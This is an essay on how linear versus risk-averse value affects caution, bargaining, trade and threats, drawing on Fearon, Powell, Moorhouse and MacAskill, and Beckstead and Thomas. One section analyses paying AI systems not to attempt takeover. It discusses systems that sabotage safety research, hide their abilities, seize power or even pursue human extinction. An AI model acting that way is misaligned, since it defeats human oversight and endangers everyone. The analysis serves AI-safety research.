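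If the government offers the rival 56%, it keeps 44% for certain. If it offers 24%, it keeps 76% when the rival is weak but has to fight when the rival is strong, and fighting is worth 24% on average. The rival is equally likely to be weak or strong, so the low offer is worth 50% on average. A linear government therefore makes the low offer and accepts an even chance of war, while a government that values the square root of its share offers 56%. The linear government would offer 56% only if the chance that the rival was strong exceeded about 62%, whereas the square-root government would do so at 35%. Linear value makes an agent a harder bargainer, and sometimes it will fight a war that a more cautious agent would have avoided.

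Even a weak party may reject a fair offer if accepting it would reveal its weakness. *Fighting rather than Bargaining* (Fearon 2007) models a government that makes offers to rebels but cannot commit to not reducing them later. Rebels who accept reveal that they would have settled for less. An AI system could face the same problem if it disclosed its real abilities in return for a reward, because its developers might then realize that a smaller reward would be enough.

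### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two parties may agree on the odds and still fight because neither can trust the other to keep a deal. Powell focuses especially on large, rapid shifts in power. A party that is about to become stronger would like to secure peace now by promising generous treatment later, but both sides know that it could break the promise then.

Suppose two linear parties divide a flow of resources each year, and a conflict would settle the division forever. The odds are even today, but next year the rival's chance of winning will rise to 80%. If the weakening party fights now, it expects 40% of the resources in every later year. If it waits, the rival will be able to get 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, by fighting, and will accept nothing less. That leaves the weakening party at most 36%, so it fights now if it is patient. Powell's condition for patient parties is

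Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the increase in the rival's chance of winning. Here the left side is 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24, which is more than the 0.2 that conflict destroys. If the rival's chance rose only to 70%, the left side would be 0.16 and the parties could keep the peace.

Even if the rival gave up everything it has this year as compensation, that would be enough only if the weakening party valued each year at less than about 94% of the year before. The linear agent that does not discount the future is therefore quick to attack a rising rival, although it was willing to wait decades for safety research. A party with square-root value would not attack in this example, however strong the rival was about to become. Even a rival certain to win would leave that party 20%, which it values as much as fighting today.

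A country that expects its rival to build superintelligence first is in the position of the weakening party, as are an AI system that expects its developers to retrain it and people who expect AI systems to outgrow their control. A promise to share the benefits later does not solve the problem, because the winner may no longer need to keep it. A deal that slows the shift in power works better, provided both sides can verify it. One company can pause alone for a while, as OpenAI did in 2026, but it can pause for longer than its lead only if its rivals make the same promise and keep it.

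Peace can also be expensive to maintain. Suppose two linear parties settle on half each, but each must spend 12% of the total every year on weapons to keep the other from attacking. Each is left with 38%, less than the 40% it expects from a decisive fight. Powell treats this as a separate cause of war that does not depend on secrets or a shift in power. An arms treaty that cut each party's spending to 5% would make peace worth 45% to each, more than either expects from fighting.

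### Moral trade

Agents with different values can gain from trading even when nobody is threatening to fight. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) examines such deals. *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) gives the example of Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who cares a lot about preventing litter. If Bob starts recycling and Annie stops littering in return, both think the world has improved.

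The gains could be far larger in space. Suppose one group wants a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and cares little about anything further away, while another values outcomes linearly and wants as many happy lives as possible anywhere. Each group starts with control of half of every galaxy, and they agree to give the first group the whole Milky Way and the second group all the others. The first group then gets all of what it wants instead of half, and the linear group gets all but one of the roughly 20 billion reachable galaxies instead of half of them.

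A linear agent does well in such trades because it can give the other group almost everything that group wants and still keep nearly all the resources. The groups may also care about different kinds of star system or different times. For example, people who want benefits soon could give up distant resources in return for more help now.

A linear agent can also gain by taking on risks that other groups want to avoid. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that even a very advanced civilization may be unable to tell whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. Suppose a group values galaxies by the square root of their number, and has a 50% chance of getting 100 galaxies and a 50% chance of getting none. It would trade that gamble for any guaranteed number of galaxies above 25. A linear agent would give any number below 50 for it, so both gain from a trade anywhere between 25 and 50.

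Two linear agents with different aims have much less to offer each other. If each wants all the galaxies for its own purpose, every galaxy one gains is lost to the other. They can both gain only if some way of using a galaxy serves both aims. Suppose each agent controls half the resources, and a shared use gives each of them a fraction h of the value of its own preferred use. If they devote everything to the shared use, each gets h instead of one half, so they should agree only if h is above one half.

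People who value happiness and people who value wisdom may be able to use the same resources to build a society whose members have plenty of both. But Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people with linear views will gain much from compromise if each view's best use of resources is very specific. They also think that similar values can make trade harder. Two people who both value worship but follow different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

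The best time for a linear agent to trade may be before everyone becomes very rich. Someone with modest needs today may give up a claim to distant galaxies in return for having those needs met. Once they can easily meet those needs themselves, they may value any further resources linearly, and the agent can no longer satisfy them with a small amount of resources. The agent therefore has a reason to negotiate early, but an early deal is useful only if the other party still honours it after their wants have changed.

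How much a linear agent can achieve then depends largely on its starting resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess, without data, that altruists are about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 were an altruist of the relevant kind, altruists would still be a small minority of those with linear preferences, about one in 100.

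*Convergence and Compromise* presents trade between people who partly agree about what is good as the most likely route to a mostly great future. Superintelligent AI might remove many obstacles to trade by finding suitable deals and making unbreakable contracts. In the essay, MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5% to 10% of the best it could be. In his summary, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, he stresses that the more optimistic part of his reasoning has a large exception, since it leaves aside futures with enormous amounts of suffering.

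### Threats

The ability to make binding agreements also makes it easier to threaten people. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can commit to mistreating animals unless he gives her resources. If he gives in, she uses the resources for things he does not value. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, animals suffer. Either way, Bob thinks the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

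Threats that people carry out can cost a linear agent far more than the resources they use up. Suppose people use a fraction t of all resources to carry out threats, each unit does k times as much harm as a unit put to good use does good, and everyone puts the rest to good use. The value of the future is then

(1 − t) − kt.

If t is 5% and harms count no more than benefits, the value falls from 1 to 0.90. If each unit does ten times as much harm, the value falls to 0.45, and at twenty times it falls slightly below zero. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that some bad outcomes may take far fewer resources to produce than the good outcomes needed to offset them.

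They find that the damage from threats depends on more than the shape of value. Threats are most serious on views that weigh harms heavily against benefits, or that hold that no amount of good can cancel out the bad. If nobody carries out threats, trade could lead to a future that is mostly great according to most of the views they consider. Linear views are the exception, because so much of the remaining value depends on who controls the resources.

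Giving in to a demand can be a mistake even when refusing that demand would lose more on average. Suppose someone demands 4% of an agent's resources, and refusing carries a 50% chance of harm equal to 10% of them. Refusing loses 5% on average, so giving in is better if this is the only demand. But if giving in encourages one more demand of the same size, the agent loses 8% in total, and an agent known to refuse would have done better.

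Moorhouse and MacAskill think preventing such threats is worth considerable sacrifice. They also warn that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat. They have not studied the subject closely, and they note that there is little public work on it, partly because describing how threats work could make them more likely. It is also unclear whether everyone would accept a legal system that reliably banned threats.

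### Paying an AI system not to rebel

In Forethought's example, an AI system has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and gets nothing if it fails. The linear version would need more than half of the universe to cooperate instead, while the concave version would need about $394. The amount also depends on how far the system trusts people to deliver what they promise.

Let p be the system's chance of a successful takeover, q the chance it assigns to receiving the payment, and x the size of the payment. If the system has linear value and the universe is worth W, it cooperates only if qx > pW, so the payment must exceed a fraction p/q of the universe. With the concave function 1 − exp(−αw), even the whole universe has a utility of only about 1. The necessary payment is then

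x > (1/α) ln(q / (q − p)).

At α = 0.01 and a 50% chance of takeover, the smallest sufficient payments are as follows, with dollars rounded up:

| Trust that people will pay | Linear value | Concave value |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 98% of the universe | $394 |
| 60% | 83% | $180 |
| 90% | 56% | $82 |
| 100% | 50% | $70 |

If the system thinks payment is no more likely than a successful takeover, no payment can buy either version's cooperation. If it thinks payment is slightly more likely, the linear version still demands nearly everything, but the concave version becomes very cheap. Forethought calculates that $394 corresponds to a wage of about 10 cents a day if the system discounts future payments at 10% a year.

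The system also has less reason to trust a promise of a very large payment. A company can show that it keeps its word by paying small sums thousands of times, but nobody can build up a record of handing over half the universe. People would have equally little reason to trust a linear system that accepted such an offer, because it might use its half to seize the rest. This is Powell's problem of shifting power, since the payment makes one side stronger.

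A linear system would also require a much larger reward than a concave one for a single task. Suppose that solving a safety problem would reduce the system's chance of takeover from 50% to 49%. To compensate, people would have to promise the linear system almost 2% of the universe if it did not take over, while the concave system would need about $2. The linear system also has more reason to submit deliberately flawed safety research and risk an audit, because a successful takeover would be worth so much to it. And an outsider who is less likely to keep a promise could win it over by offering more, since it responds to the size of a promise as well as its credibility.

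Forethought therefore recommends that AI companies try to train their systems to be risk-averse about resources. Companies could offer a system choices between real payments, reward the choices that fit the concave function, and let the system spend its winnings on things people have checked are safe. A risk-averse system could still do useful work, because a company can design the system's bonuses to encourage bold decisions with the company's money, as hedge funds do with their traders.

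The proposal depends on uncertain assumptions. The system must believe that payment is more likely than a successful takeover, which an extremely powerful system may not. Forethought expects that weaker systems will come first, and that people could pay them to reveal their goals or help with safety research. The training must also work when the stakes are far higher than any the system has seen. Researchers could train a system on prizes below $1,000 and then test it with prizes up to $100,000, but they can't safely test it with a real chance to take over the world. Forethought reports that in early experiments with language models, caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomical ones.

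The payments might also help a system gain power. Forethought replies that such systems will probably hold important positions anyway, and compares the payments to expensive wine that a dictator gives his generals. The wine does little to help them stage a coup but may make them less inclined to try.

A more serious objection is that concave value creates new dangers. Suppose a system likes blue paperclips and dislikes red ones, and applies the same function to the number of blue ones minus the number of red ones. It would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. A linear system would treat that risk as a loss of 0.00002 paperclips. A concave system that cared about human welfare might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly help people greatly, because it slightly raised the risk of a terrible future. Forethought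 adds that such a system might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out something worse. It therefore advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with a goal of simply maximizing welfare.

A system might also decide that it is foolish to prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe. Forethought agrees that the preference looks unwise but argues that the system would have no obvious reason to abandon it. The preference satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and does not change when the system considers many independent choices of the same kind. This suggests such a system could remain cautious after much reflection, but it does not show that training would produce one.

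### A reputation for gambling

Other agents will respond to what they know about a linear agent's attitude to risk. Suppose a linear agent and a partner can each produce 0.4 alone, or 1 together, which they share equally. The linear agent manages the joint fund and can bet all of it, with a 55% chance of doubling it and a 45% chance of losing everything. The bet raises the expected value of each share from 0.5 to 0.55, so the linear agent takes it.

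A partner that values outcomes by their square root considers its half of this bet no better than a guaranteed 0.30. If it foresees the bet, it stays out and keeps its own 0.4. The linear agent then has only its own 0.4, which it can bet for an expected 0.44. It would have done better to promise credibly not to bet the partner's half. It could then have bet its own 0.5 for an expected 0.55, the same as its expected share from betting the whole fund.

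A linear agent gains nothing by gambling with its partners' money if it can gamble with its own. It should therefore be happy to keep the two separate and let someone else verify this. The separation matters more to the partners when bets are repeated. If the agent took the same bet ten times and staked the whole fund each time, the fund's expected value would rise to about 2.6 times the original, but the chance of having anything left would be 0.25%.

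Some stakes cannot be divided this way. A superintelligent system that endangers a company's shareholders also endangers everyone else, so others have a reason to stop a company that would accept a high risk of failure. Suppose the linear rival in the first example is offered half of the resources in a settlement, but expects the other party to gamble afterwards with a 30% chance of destroying everything. The rival then expects only 35% of the resources from settling, less than the 40% it expects from fighting. To avoid a fight, the other party would have to offer the rival at least 57% or give up the gamble.

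Rivals may also tolerate a risk-taking agent until they understand it. Powell argues that Britain went to war in 1939 partly because it had become more certain about Hitler's aims. Earlier concessions made sense while he might have been willing to stop, but by 1939 British leaders increasingly believed that no concessions they were willing to make would satisfy him. More information about an agent does not always make a deal easier. If rivals correctly believe that a linear agent will keep trying to take everything, they may prefer to fight it early.

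But a reputation for accepting risk can also bring better terms. The linear party in the earlier example got about 62% because its rival was more afraid of a fight. An agent may pretend to be more reckless than it is, which is another case of Fearon's incentive to mislead. This works best against a timid rival that cannot leave or strike first, and it is a poor strategy with partners who have other options.

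Concern for its reputation also does little to restrain an AI system or government that could seize permanent control, because it would no longer need anyone's trust afterward. Its partners have to limit that power in advance, for example by sharing control of the computers needed to run the most capable systems. A linear agent should accept such limits if it expects to gain more from cooperating than from trying to take control.

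## How much of the gap with concave value closes

An agent with concave value has every reason for caution that a linear agent has. Both can choose better once they know more, overestimate their favourite plans, and lose when a fight destroys resources. These reasons may therefore move both agents toward caution by the same amount, leaving the gap between them unchanged. We have to give both agents the same decision to see whether their choices come closer.

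### The same choice for both agents

In the earlier two-period example, a bold plan had a 50% chance of being worth 1 and was otherwise worthless, a modest plan was worth 0.4, and waiting reduced all payoffs by 5%. When neither agent can wait, the linear agent takes the bold plan. An agent that values the square root of its payoff takes the modest plan, because it values that plan at √0.4, or about 0.63, and the bold plan at 0.5.

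Now let both agents wait for a signal that is right with probability q. To the square-root agent, waiting is worth

√0.95 × (0.5q + 0.5 × √0.4).

This exceeds 0.63 when q is above about 67%, while the linear agent waits when q is above about 65%. With a signal better than 67%, both agents wait, then choose the bold plan after good news and the modest plan after bad news. With a signal worse than 65%, the linear agent chooses the bold plan immediately and the square-root agent chooses the modest plan. Between 65% and 67%, the linear agent waits while the square-root agent permanently gives up the bold plan.

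We can also keep the signal perfect and vary the bold plan's chance of success:

| | Linear value | Square-root value |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot wait: bets if the chance is above | 40% | 63% |
| Can wait: settles at once if the chance is below | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| Can wait: bets at once if the chance is above | 88% | 96% |

Without the option to wait, the agents disagree whenever the chance of success is between 40% and 63%, a range of 23 percentage points. Adding the option reduces the disagreement to about 9 points, mostly where the bold plan is already likely to succeed.

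However, the option to wait can also widen the gap. Suppose the modest plan is worth 0.01 instead of 0.4. Without waiting, the agents disagree only when the bold plan's chance of success is between 1% and 10%. If they can wait to learn for certain whether it will succeed, the linear agent still bets at once when the chance is above 16%, while the square-root agent waits unless it is above 79%. An agent that learns the bold plan will fail can fall back on the modest plan. That fallback is worth a hundredth of the prize to the linear agent but a tenth of it to the square-root agent, so only the square-root agent has much to gain from learning.

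This disagreement nearly disappears if the agents can use what they learn to make a better attempt. Suppose a second bold plan succeeds exactly when the first fails. The linear agent then waits unless one of the plans has more than a 95% chance of success, and the square-root agent waits unless one has more than a 97.5% chance. The value of the modest plan hardly matters, because neither agent expects to need it.

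### Decisions with only two outcomes

The shape of value makes no difference at all when every option leads either to full success or to total failure. If success has size 1 and failure size 0, the expected value of an option with a chance P of success is

u(0) + P × (u(1) − u(0)).

When the only outcomes are success and failure, any agent that prefers success maximizes expected value by maximizing P, the probability of success. In the earlier timing model, a launch either secured the future or lost everything, so the best delay was 30 years for both linear and concave agents. These agents can disagree only if there is an outcome between success and failure, or if waiting changes how much a success is worth.

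The agents also often agree when a safe outcome is close to the best one. In the example with three safeguards, holding back was worth 0.99. The linear agent launches if the risk of disaster is below 1%, and the square-root agent if it is below 0.5%. Both launch when the safeguards fail independently and the risk is 0.1%, and both hold back when a shared mistake raises the risk to 2%.

Shrinkage can lead both agents to the same choice by changing only one agent's decision. The laboratory that corrected its estimated chance of success from 60% to 36% had a safe outcome worth 0.4. The square-root agent would hold back at either estimate, while the linear agent would hold back only at 36%. In the cooperation case, both agents prefer a settlement to a destructive fight, but they demand different shares.

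### Three situations

Whether the gap closes depends mainly on how caution affects the best outcomes. The concave agent in this table has value capped at a low level, so a single flourishing galaxy already gives it most of the value it could get.

| Situation | Linear agent | Agent with a low ceiling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution keeps the best outcomes reachable | Waits while the odds improve fast enough | Waits, perhaps slightly longer | Nearly closes |
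| Caution means settling permanently for one galaxy out of 20 billion | Takes any bet with a chance above 5 in 100 billion | Bets only if success is very likely | Remains |
| The best outcome is about to become unreachable | Gambles now | Settles | Remains |

For permanent settlement, correcting the estimates closes almost none of the gap. If the agent decides it has overestimated the prize a thousandfold, its break-even probability rises only from 5 in 100 billion to 5 in 100 million. To raise it to 40%, the agent would have to cut its estimate of the prize by a factor of 8 billion.

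Concavity alone does not close this gap either. The square-root agent would also give up the single galaxy for about a 7 in a million chance of the larger future, or about 2 in 10,000 after the thousandfold correction. An agent would reject such gambles only if its value had an upper limit and the small future already came close to it. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrative figures for bounded views, common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 times as much as the best future, so the agent would require an 80% chance of the best future.

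The same difference appears when an opportunity is closing. Return to the two bold plans and a modest plan worth 0.4, and let c be the chance that the bold plans are no longer available after the delay. If they remain available, the agent will know which one works. For the linear agent, waiting is worth

0.95 × (1 − 0.6c),

so it gambles at once if c is above about 79%. The square-root agent never gambles in this example. It waits as long as c is below about 96%, and above that it takes the modest plan at once.

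A country with a rising rival may face such a choice. But an estimate of c can be wrong, and people who already want to gamble have a reason to exaggerate c. The agent should examine the claim that time is running out at least as carefully as the claim that the gamble will succeed.

### Bounded value in a large universe

The gap can also close because many agents with bounded value should act almost as linear agents do. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the whole universe is probably far larger than the part we can observe, and may be infinite. If so, it very likely contains a vast number of other civilizations. If an agent's value has a ceiling that applies to the universe as a whole, humanity's contribution moves the total only slightly. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so the agent should value that contribution almost linearly.

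Suppose the rest of the universe contains an amount of good B, measured in units of the best future humanity could achieve. The break-even probability for a safe outcome of size s is then

(u(B + s) − u(B)) / (u(B + 1) − u(B)).

For a safe outcome of 0.4, this gives:

| Good elsewhere (B) | √x | x / (1 + x) | 1 − exp(−5x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 57% | 87% |
| 1 | 44% | 50% | 87% |
| 10 | 41% | 42% | 87% |
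| 100 | 40% | 40% | 87% |

The function x / (1 + x) has a ceiling of 1, yet an agent with this value function chooses almost exactly as a linear agent would once there is enough good elsewhere. The exponential function in the last column is an exception. How sharply it bends between two amounts depends only on the distance between them, so adding good elsewhere doesn't change the agent's choices. But a universe with even one other best future would already be within 1% of this function's ceiling, and hardly anything humanity did would matter. The argument therefore requires a value function that bends only over amounts of good much larger than humanity could produce, which is a natural assumption if the ceiling applies to an entire universe.

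An agent can avoid the argument by applying the ceiling to the difference humanity makes, regardless of what happens elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such views violate stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of total good, and more likely to reach some level.

For example, suppose the rest of the universe holds either 0 or 1 unit of good, with equal probability. One plan adds 0.5 in both cases, for a total of 0.5 or 1.5. A bolder plan adds 1.6 if there is nothing elsewhere but destroys 0.4 if there is 1 unit, for a total of 1.6 or 0.6. The bolder plan is better for the universe, because its equally likely totals are 0.6 and 1.6 rather than 0.5 and 1.5. But an agent that cares only about the difference it makes, and whose value is concave enough, prefers the plan that always adds 0.5.

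Such an agent may also be far from prudent. According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, it is hard to believe that badness has a limit, since making a hellish future ten times as large seems to make it many times worse. If value has a low upper limit but no lower limit, the worst future that humanity could create across some 10²² accessible star systems would be more than 10²² times as bad as common-sense utopia is good. Even a tiny chance of that future would then make humanity's survival bad in expectation, and the agent might prefer extinction.

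Adding a floor creates a different problem, because the agent is then cautious when things are good but reckless when they are bad. Near the floor, making a terrible future far larger hardly lowers its value, so an agent in such a future might accept a 50% chance of making it vastly worse in return for a 50% chance of repairing it.

Many people are unsure which shape of value is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider someone who gives equal credence to one unbounded view and two bounded ones. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on each bounded view. The simple average is about 0.53, so this person would want slightly better than even odds before risking that utopia for the best future.

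But the simple average assumes that the best future is equally far above extinction on all three views. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realize that the universe we can affect is more than a billion times larger than people had thought. Someone who always held that distance equal across views would have responded by giving the unbounded view less than a billionth of its former weight in decisions of a known size, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find absurd. On the methods of comparison they consider most plausible, more is at stake on the unbounded view, so it has more influence over choices between options that are all better than extinction. They do not draw strong conclusions from this, because plausible methods still rank different options as best.

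### Reckless and timid theories

Both a linear agent and one with a low ceiling on value reach conclusions that most people find hard to accept. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show this with a story about a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, and then keeps offering exchanges that each multiply the prize by ten and reduce its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living another day.

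Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to rank such prospects must have at least one of three unwelcome properties:

- A reckless theory recommends giving up any guaranteed payoff, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one.
- A timid theory sometimes permits an agent to refuse an arbitrarily large increase in a payoff to avoid an arbitrarily slight fall in its probability.
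- A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The proof uses the devil's method. If a theory is not timid, a large enough increase in the prize always makes up for a slight fall in its probability. A chain of such improvements can bring the probability arbitrarily close to zero. If the theory is also transitive, it must rank the last ticket above the first, so it is reckless.

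An agent that maximizes expected value is reckless exactly when the value it assigns to outcomes has no ceiling. It will give up a guaranteed payoff for a chance p of any prize worth more than 1/p times as much, and without a ceiling such a prize always exists. The square-root agent is therefore as reckless as the linear one in this sense. It accepts all 50,000 exchanges, because each multiplies the value of the prize by about 3.2. An agent with a ceiling stops once the prize on its ticket is worth more than 99.9% of the ceiling.

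Stopping has its own problems. On a timid theory, the best action today may depend on events in remote regions of space and time that nobody can influence. Beckstead and Thomas add that timidity tends to require implausibly extreme risk aversion, and that even timid theories recommend some long shots. Reckless theories conflict with plausible principles about when one prospect is better than another, and they rank any chance of an infinite payoff above every finite guarantee. Beckstead and Thomas do not think an agent can avoid these problems by being unsure which theory is right. An agent that handles uncertainty about value by maximizing expected utility becomes reckless if it gives any credence to a reckless theory.

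*On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) defines fanaticism to cover disasters as well as prizes, so for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is worse. A linear agent may therefore make large sacrifices for safety. If the worst feasible future is as bad as the best is good, an agent otherwise certain of the best future would give up as many as 40 of its 20 billion galaxies to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of the worst. Whether the agent gambles or holds back depends on which option carries the extreme possibility.

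### What background uncertainty requires

The philosopher Christian Tarsney has argued that stochastic dominance can explain why agents should usually follow expected value without requiring them to accept every long shot. On his view, a rational agent must reject dominated options but need not always maximize expected value. This requirement becomes much stronger when the agent is very uncertain about how much good there is elsewhere, because adding the same uncertain background to two options can make one dominate the other.

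The effect is easy to calculate if the background follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and tails that fall off exponentially. Let b be its scale, again in units of the best future. A bet that pays 1 with probability p, and otherwise nothing, then dominates a guaranteed s if

p > (1 − exp(−s/b)) / (1 − exp(−1/b)).

With s = 0.4, the threshold is 52% when b is 1, 41% when b is 10, and 40.1% when b is 100. So as the background becomes more uncertain, the minimum odds at which every agent must bet fall towards the linear agent's 40%. This is another way concave agents end up choosing as linear agents do.

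For long shots, however, the threshold levels off at about s/b once the prize is very large compared with b. An agent offered a guaranteed gain of a millionth of b can therefore refuse any bet with less than about a one-in-a-million chance of success, however large the prize.

This limits what an agent with linear value must accept, but only if it stops treating expected value as decisive. The result also depends on the tails of the background. If the background followed a normal distribution, whose tails are thinner, no bet that might fail would dominate a guaranteed gain.

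### When expected value is undefined

The linear agent assumes that its options have expected values. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026) that they may not. He examines views that count lives equally regardless of place or time, add up their value and rank risky options by expected value.

The difficulty already appears in the Pasadena game, which pays 2 with probability 1/2, −2 with probability 1/4, 8/3 with probability 1/8, and so on. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series

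1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

Adding these terms in different orders can give any total, so the game has no expected value. Nobody expects to play this game, but Wilkinson gives a more realistic model with the same problem. Life spreads to many places so far apart that no disaster can reach them all. Each settlement founds new ones at least as fast as settlements die out, and life there may be good or bad on average. For a total value v, the simplified probability density is

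a / (b + |v|^(3/2)),

where a and b are positive constants. Extreme values are rare, but not rare enough. The good outcomes contribute plus infinity to the expected value and the bad ones minus infinity, so their sum is undefined.

An agent that gives this model any chance of being right faces the same problem, because mixing the model with others that lack the problem does not remove it. Expected value alone then cannot rank any two of the agent's options, even two identical ones. The cosmological picture used so far, in which humanity can reach only 20 billion galaxies, avoids this result. But Wilkinson doubts that we know enough physics to rule out the problematic model completely.

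One remedy is to be risk-averse about good outcomes and risk-seeking about bad ones, so that extreme values count for less. Wilkinson illustrates this with the square root. With these tails, a cube root would work, but the expected value of √v still grows logarithmically without limit. The square-root agent may therefore be no better off here than the linear agent.

Wilkinson prefers an extension of expected value that stays neutral towards risk. It leaves out equal fractions of probability at the best and worst ends, calculates the expected value of the rest, and finds the limit as those fractions shrink to zero. To compare two options, it applies this procedure to the difference in their values at each point of their distributions. The extension violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's axiom about mixing in a third outcome, but it can compare the options that the original theory could not.

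Undefined expected values also give the linear agent an extreme preference. If the long-run future is more likely to be good than bad, any increase in the chance that it happens, or in the chance that it is good, outweighs every finite guaranteed gain. The agent would then refuse a permanent settlement on a single planet or galaxy for the slightest improvement in those chances, and no finite correction to its estimate of the prize would change that. But for the same reason, it would accept any finite loss from delay if safety work improved those chances. Undefined expected values therefore sharpen the split between temporary caution, which the agent accepts, and permanent settlement, which it refuses.

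### The dispute over maxipok

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, maxipok, under which a linear agent would look very cautious. Under this rule, people acting for the general good should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule doesn't consider how good the future will be if catastrophe is avoided.

If every future is either a catastrophe worth almost nothing or a success worth about the same high amount, linear and concave agents should both follow maxipok, because they are choosing between only two outcomes. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this assumption Dichotomy and argues that it is probably false. To show what maxipok leaves out, it divides the benefit of an action into two parts:

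(Pₓ − P_b) K_b + Pₓ (Kₓ − K_b).

P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if we avoid it. The subscript x stands for taking the action and b for doing nothing useful. The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from improving the futures in which we avoid it.

Suppose P is 80% and K is 0.1, the upper end of MacAskill's estimate for a surviving future. Raising P by one percentage point adds 0.001 to expected value, while raising K by 0.01 adds 0.008. The two improvements may not be equally easy, but maxipok gives no weight to the larger one. An agent following maxipok would also accept the strong world government that removes a 1% risk of extinction but reduces the future's value by 5%.

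There are several ways to defend Dichotomy. Any society above some moral threshold might eventually converge on the best way to live, though a secure dictator might never do so. Value might also have a low ceiling that most surviving societies would approach, although such ceilings face the difficulties described above. Finally, the best use of resources might be so much better than any other that futures without it are nearly worthless by comparison.

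*Beyond Existential Risk* leaves this last claim open. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second, which suggests that some experiences are far better than others. But the perceived strength of light, sound and weight rises only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may follow a similar rule. Straw polls also suggest that most people would refuse a 50–50 gamble between death and an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences, though perhaps only because they do not want to die.

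Even if one use of resources is far better than the rest, different groups may each control part of space. If the group that favours the best use controls 40% of the galaxies, the future has about 40% of its possible value, an outcome between catastrophe and complete success.

Intermediate futures of this kind make the two agents disagree again. Suppose one policy gives a 50% chance of the best future, another gives a 90% chance of a future worth 0.4, and both otherwise end in extinction. The linear agent prefers the first policy, because its expected value is 0.5 and the second's is 0.36. The square-root agent prefers the second, which has an expected utility of about 0.57, compared with 0.5 for the first. If a future worth 0.4 counts as OK, maxipok also favours the second policy, so following maxipok would lead the linear agent to choose the policy it values less.

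One defence is that only extinction has lasting effects. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that AI could make institutions permanent. It also points out that this defence would support a different rule, maximizing the chance that some civilization originating from humans survives. That rule would give little priority to making AI safe, since AI systems that replaced humanity could carry on such a civilization.

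A reader of *Against Maxipok*, a forum post making the same case, objected that maxipok is a heuristic and so cannot be true or false. On this view, the real target is "strong maxipok", the claim that nearly everyone acting impartially for good consequences should use the rule as a guide. The objection is a fair defence of what Bostrom wrote, since he called maxipok at best a rule of thumb, but a rule of thumb still needs limits. A linear agent can rely on maxipok when the surviving futures it might bring about are of similar value, and should set it aside when an action lowers the risk of catastrophe by permanently making the future worse.

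### Whether the reasons were chosen to fit the conclusion

We should be suspicious when an agent with as unusual an attitude to risk as the linear agent turns out to have five separate reasons to behave as most people would wish. Someone alarmed by its gambles might look for considerations against them, and would probably find some. If they started with ten considerations, five on each side, and mentioned only the cautious ones, their list would be just as impressive.

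The reasons that can make a linear agent cautious often favour boldness instead. Option value favours the riskier plan when the agent can abandon it, a heavy tail in true values makes a very high estimate more credible, and linear value makes an agent a harder bargainer. The reasons also don't remove the most uncomfortable conclusion, which is that a linear agent choosing between one galaxy for certain and a tiny chance of all of them still gambles.

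This reply shows that the reasons are not biased towards caution, but their sizes depend on guesses. In the timing model, different assumptions about background risk can give a delay of 30 years or none, even when both calculations are correct. To guard against bias in these guesses, the agent can write down its estimates before calculating what they imply, and ask people who favour the opposite decision for their own estimates.

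The five reasons also overlap. Irreversibility matters mostly because the agent may learn something later, so counting learning and irreversibility as two arguments partly counts the same gain twice. An agent that corrects an inflated estimate should likewise use the corrected figure when it calculates the value of waiting. Otherwise it will credit waiting with preventing an error it has already corrected, and will wait too long.

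A laboratory that has spent billions on a system, however, would find it more convenient to learn that expected value favours an immediate launch. It should apply the same tests to that result and ask whether it would have trusted the calculation if the answer had been to wait.
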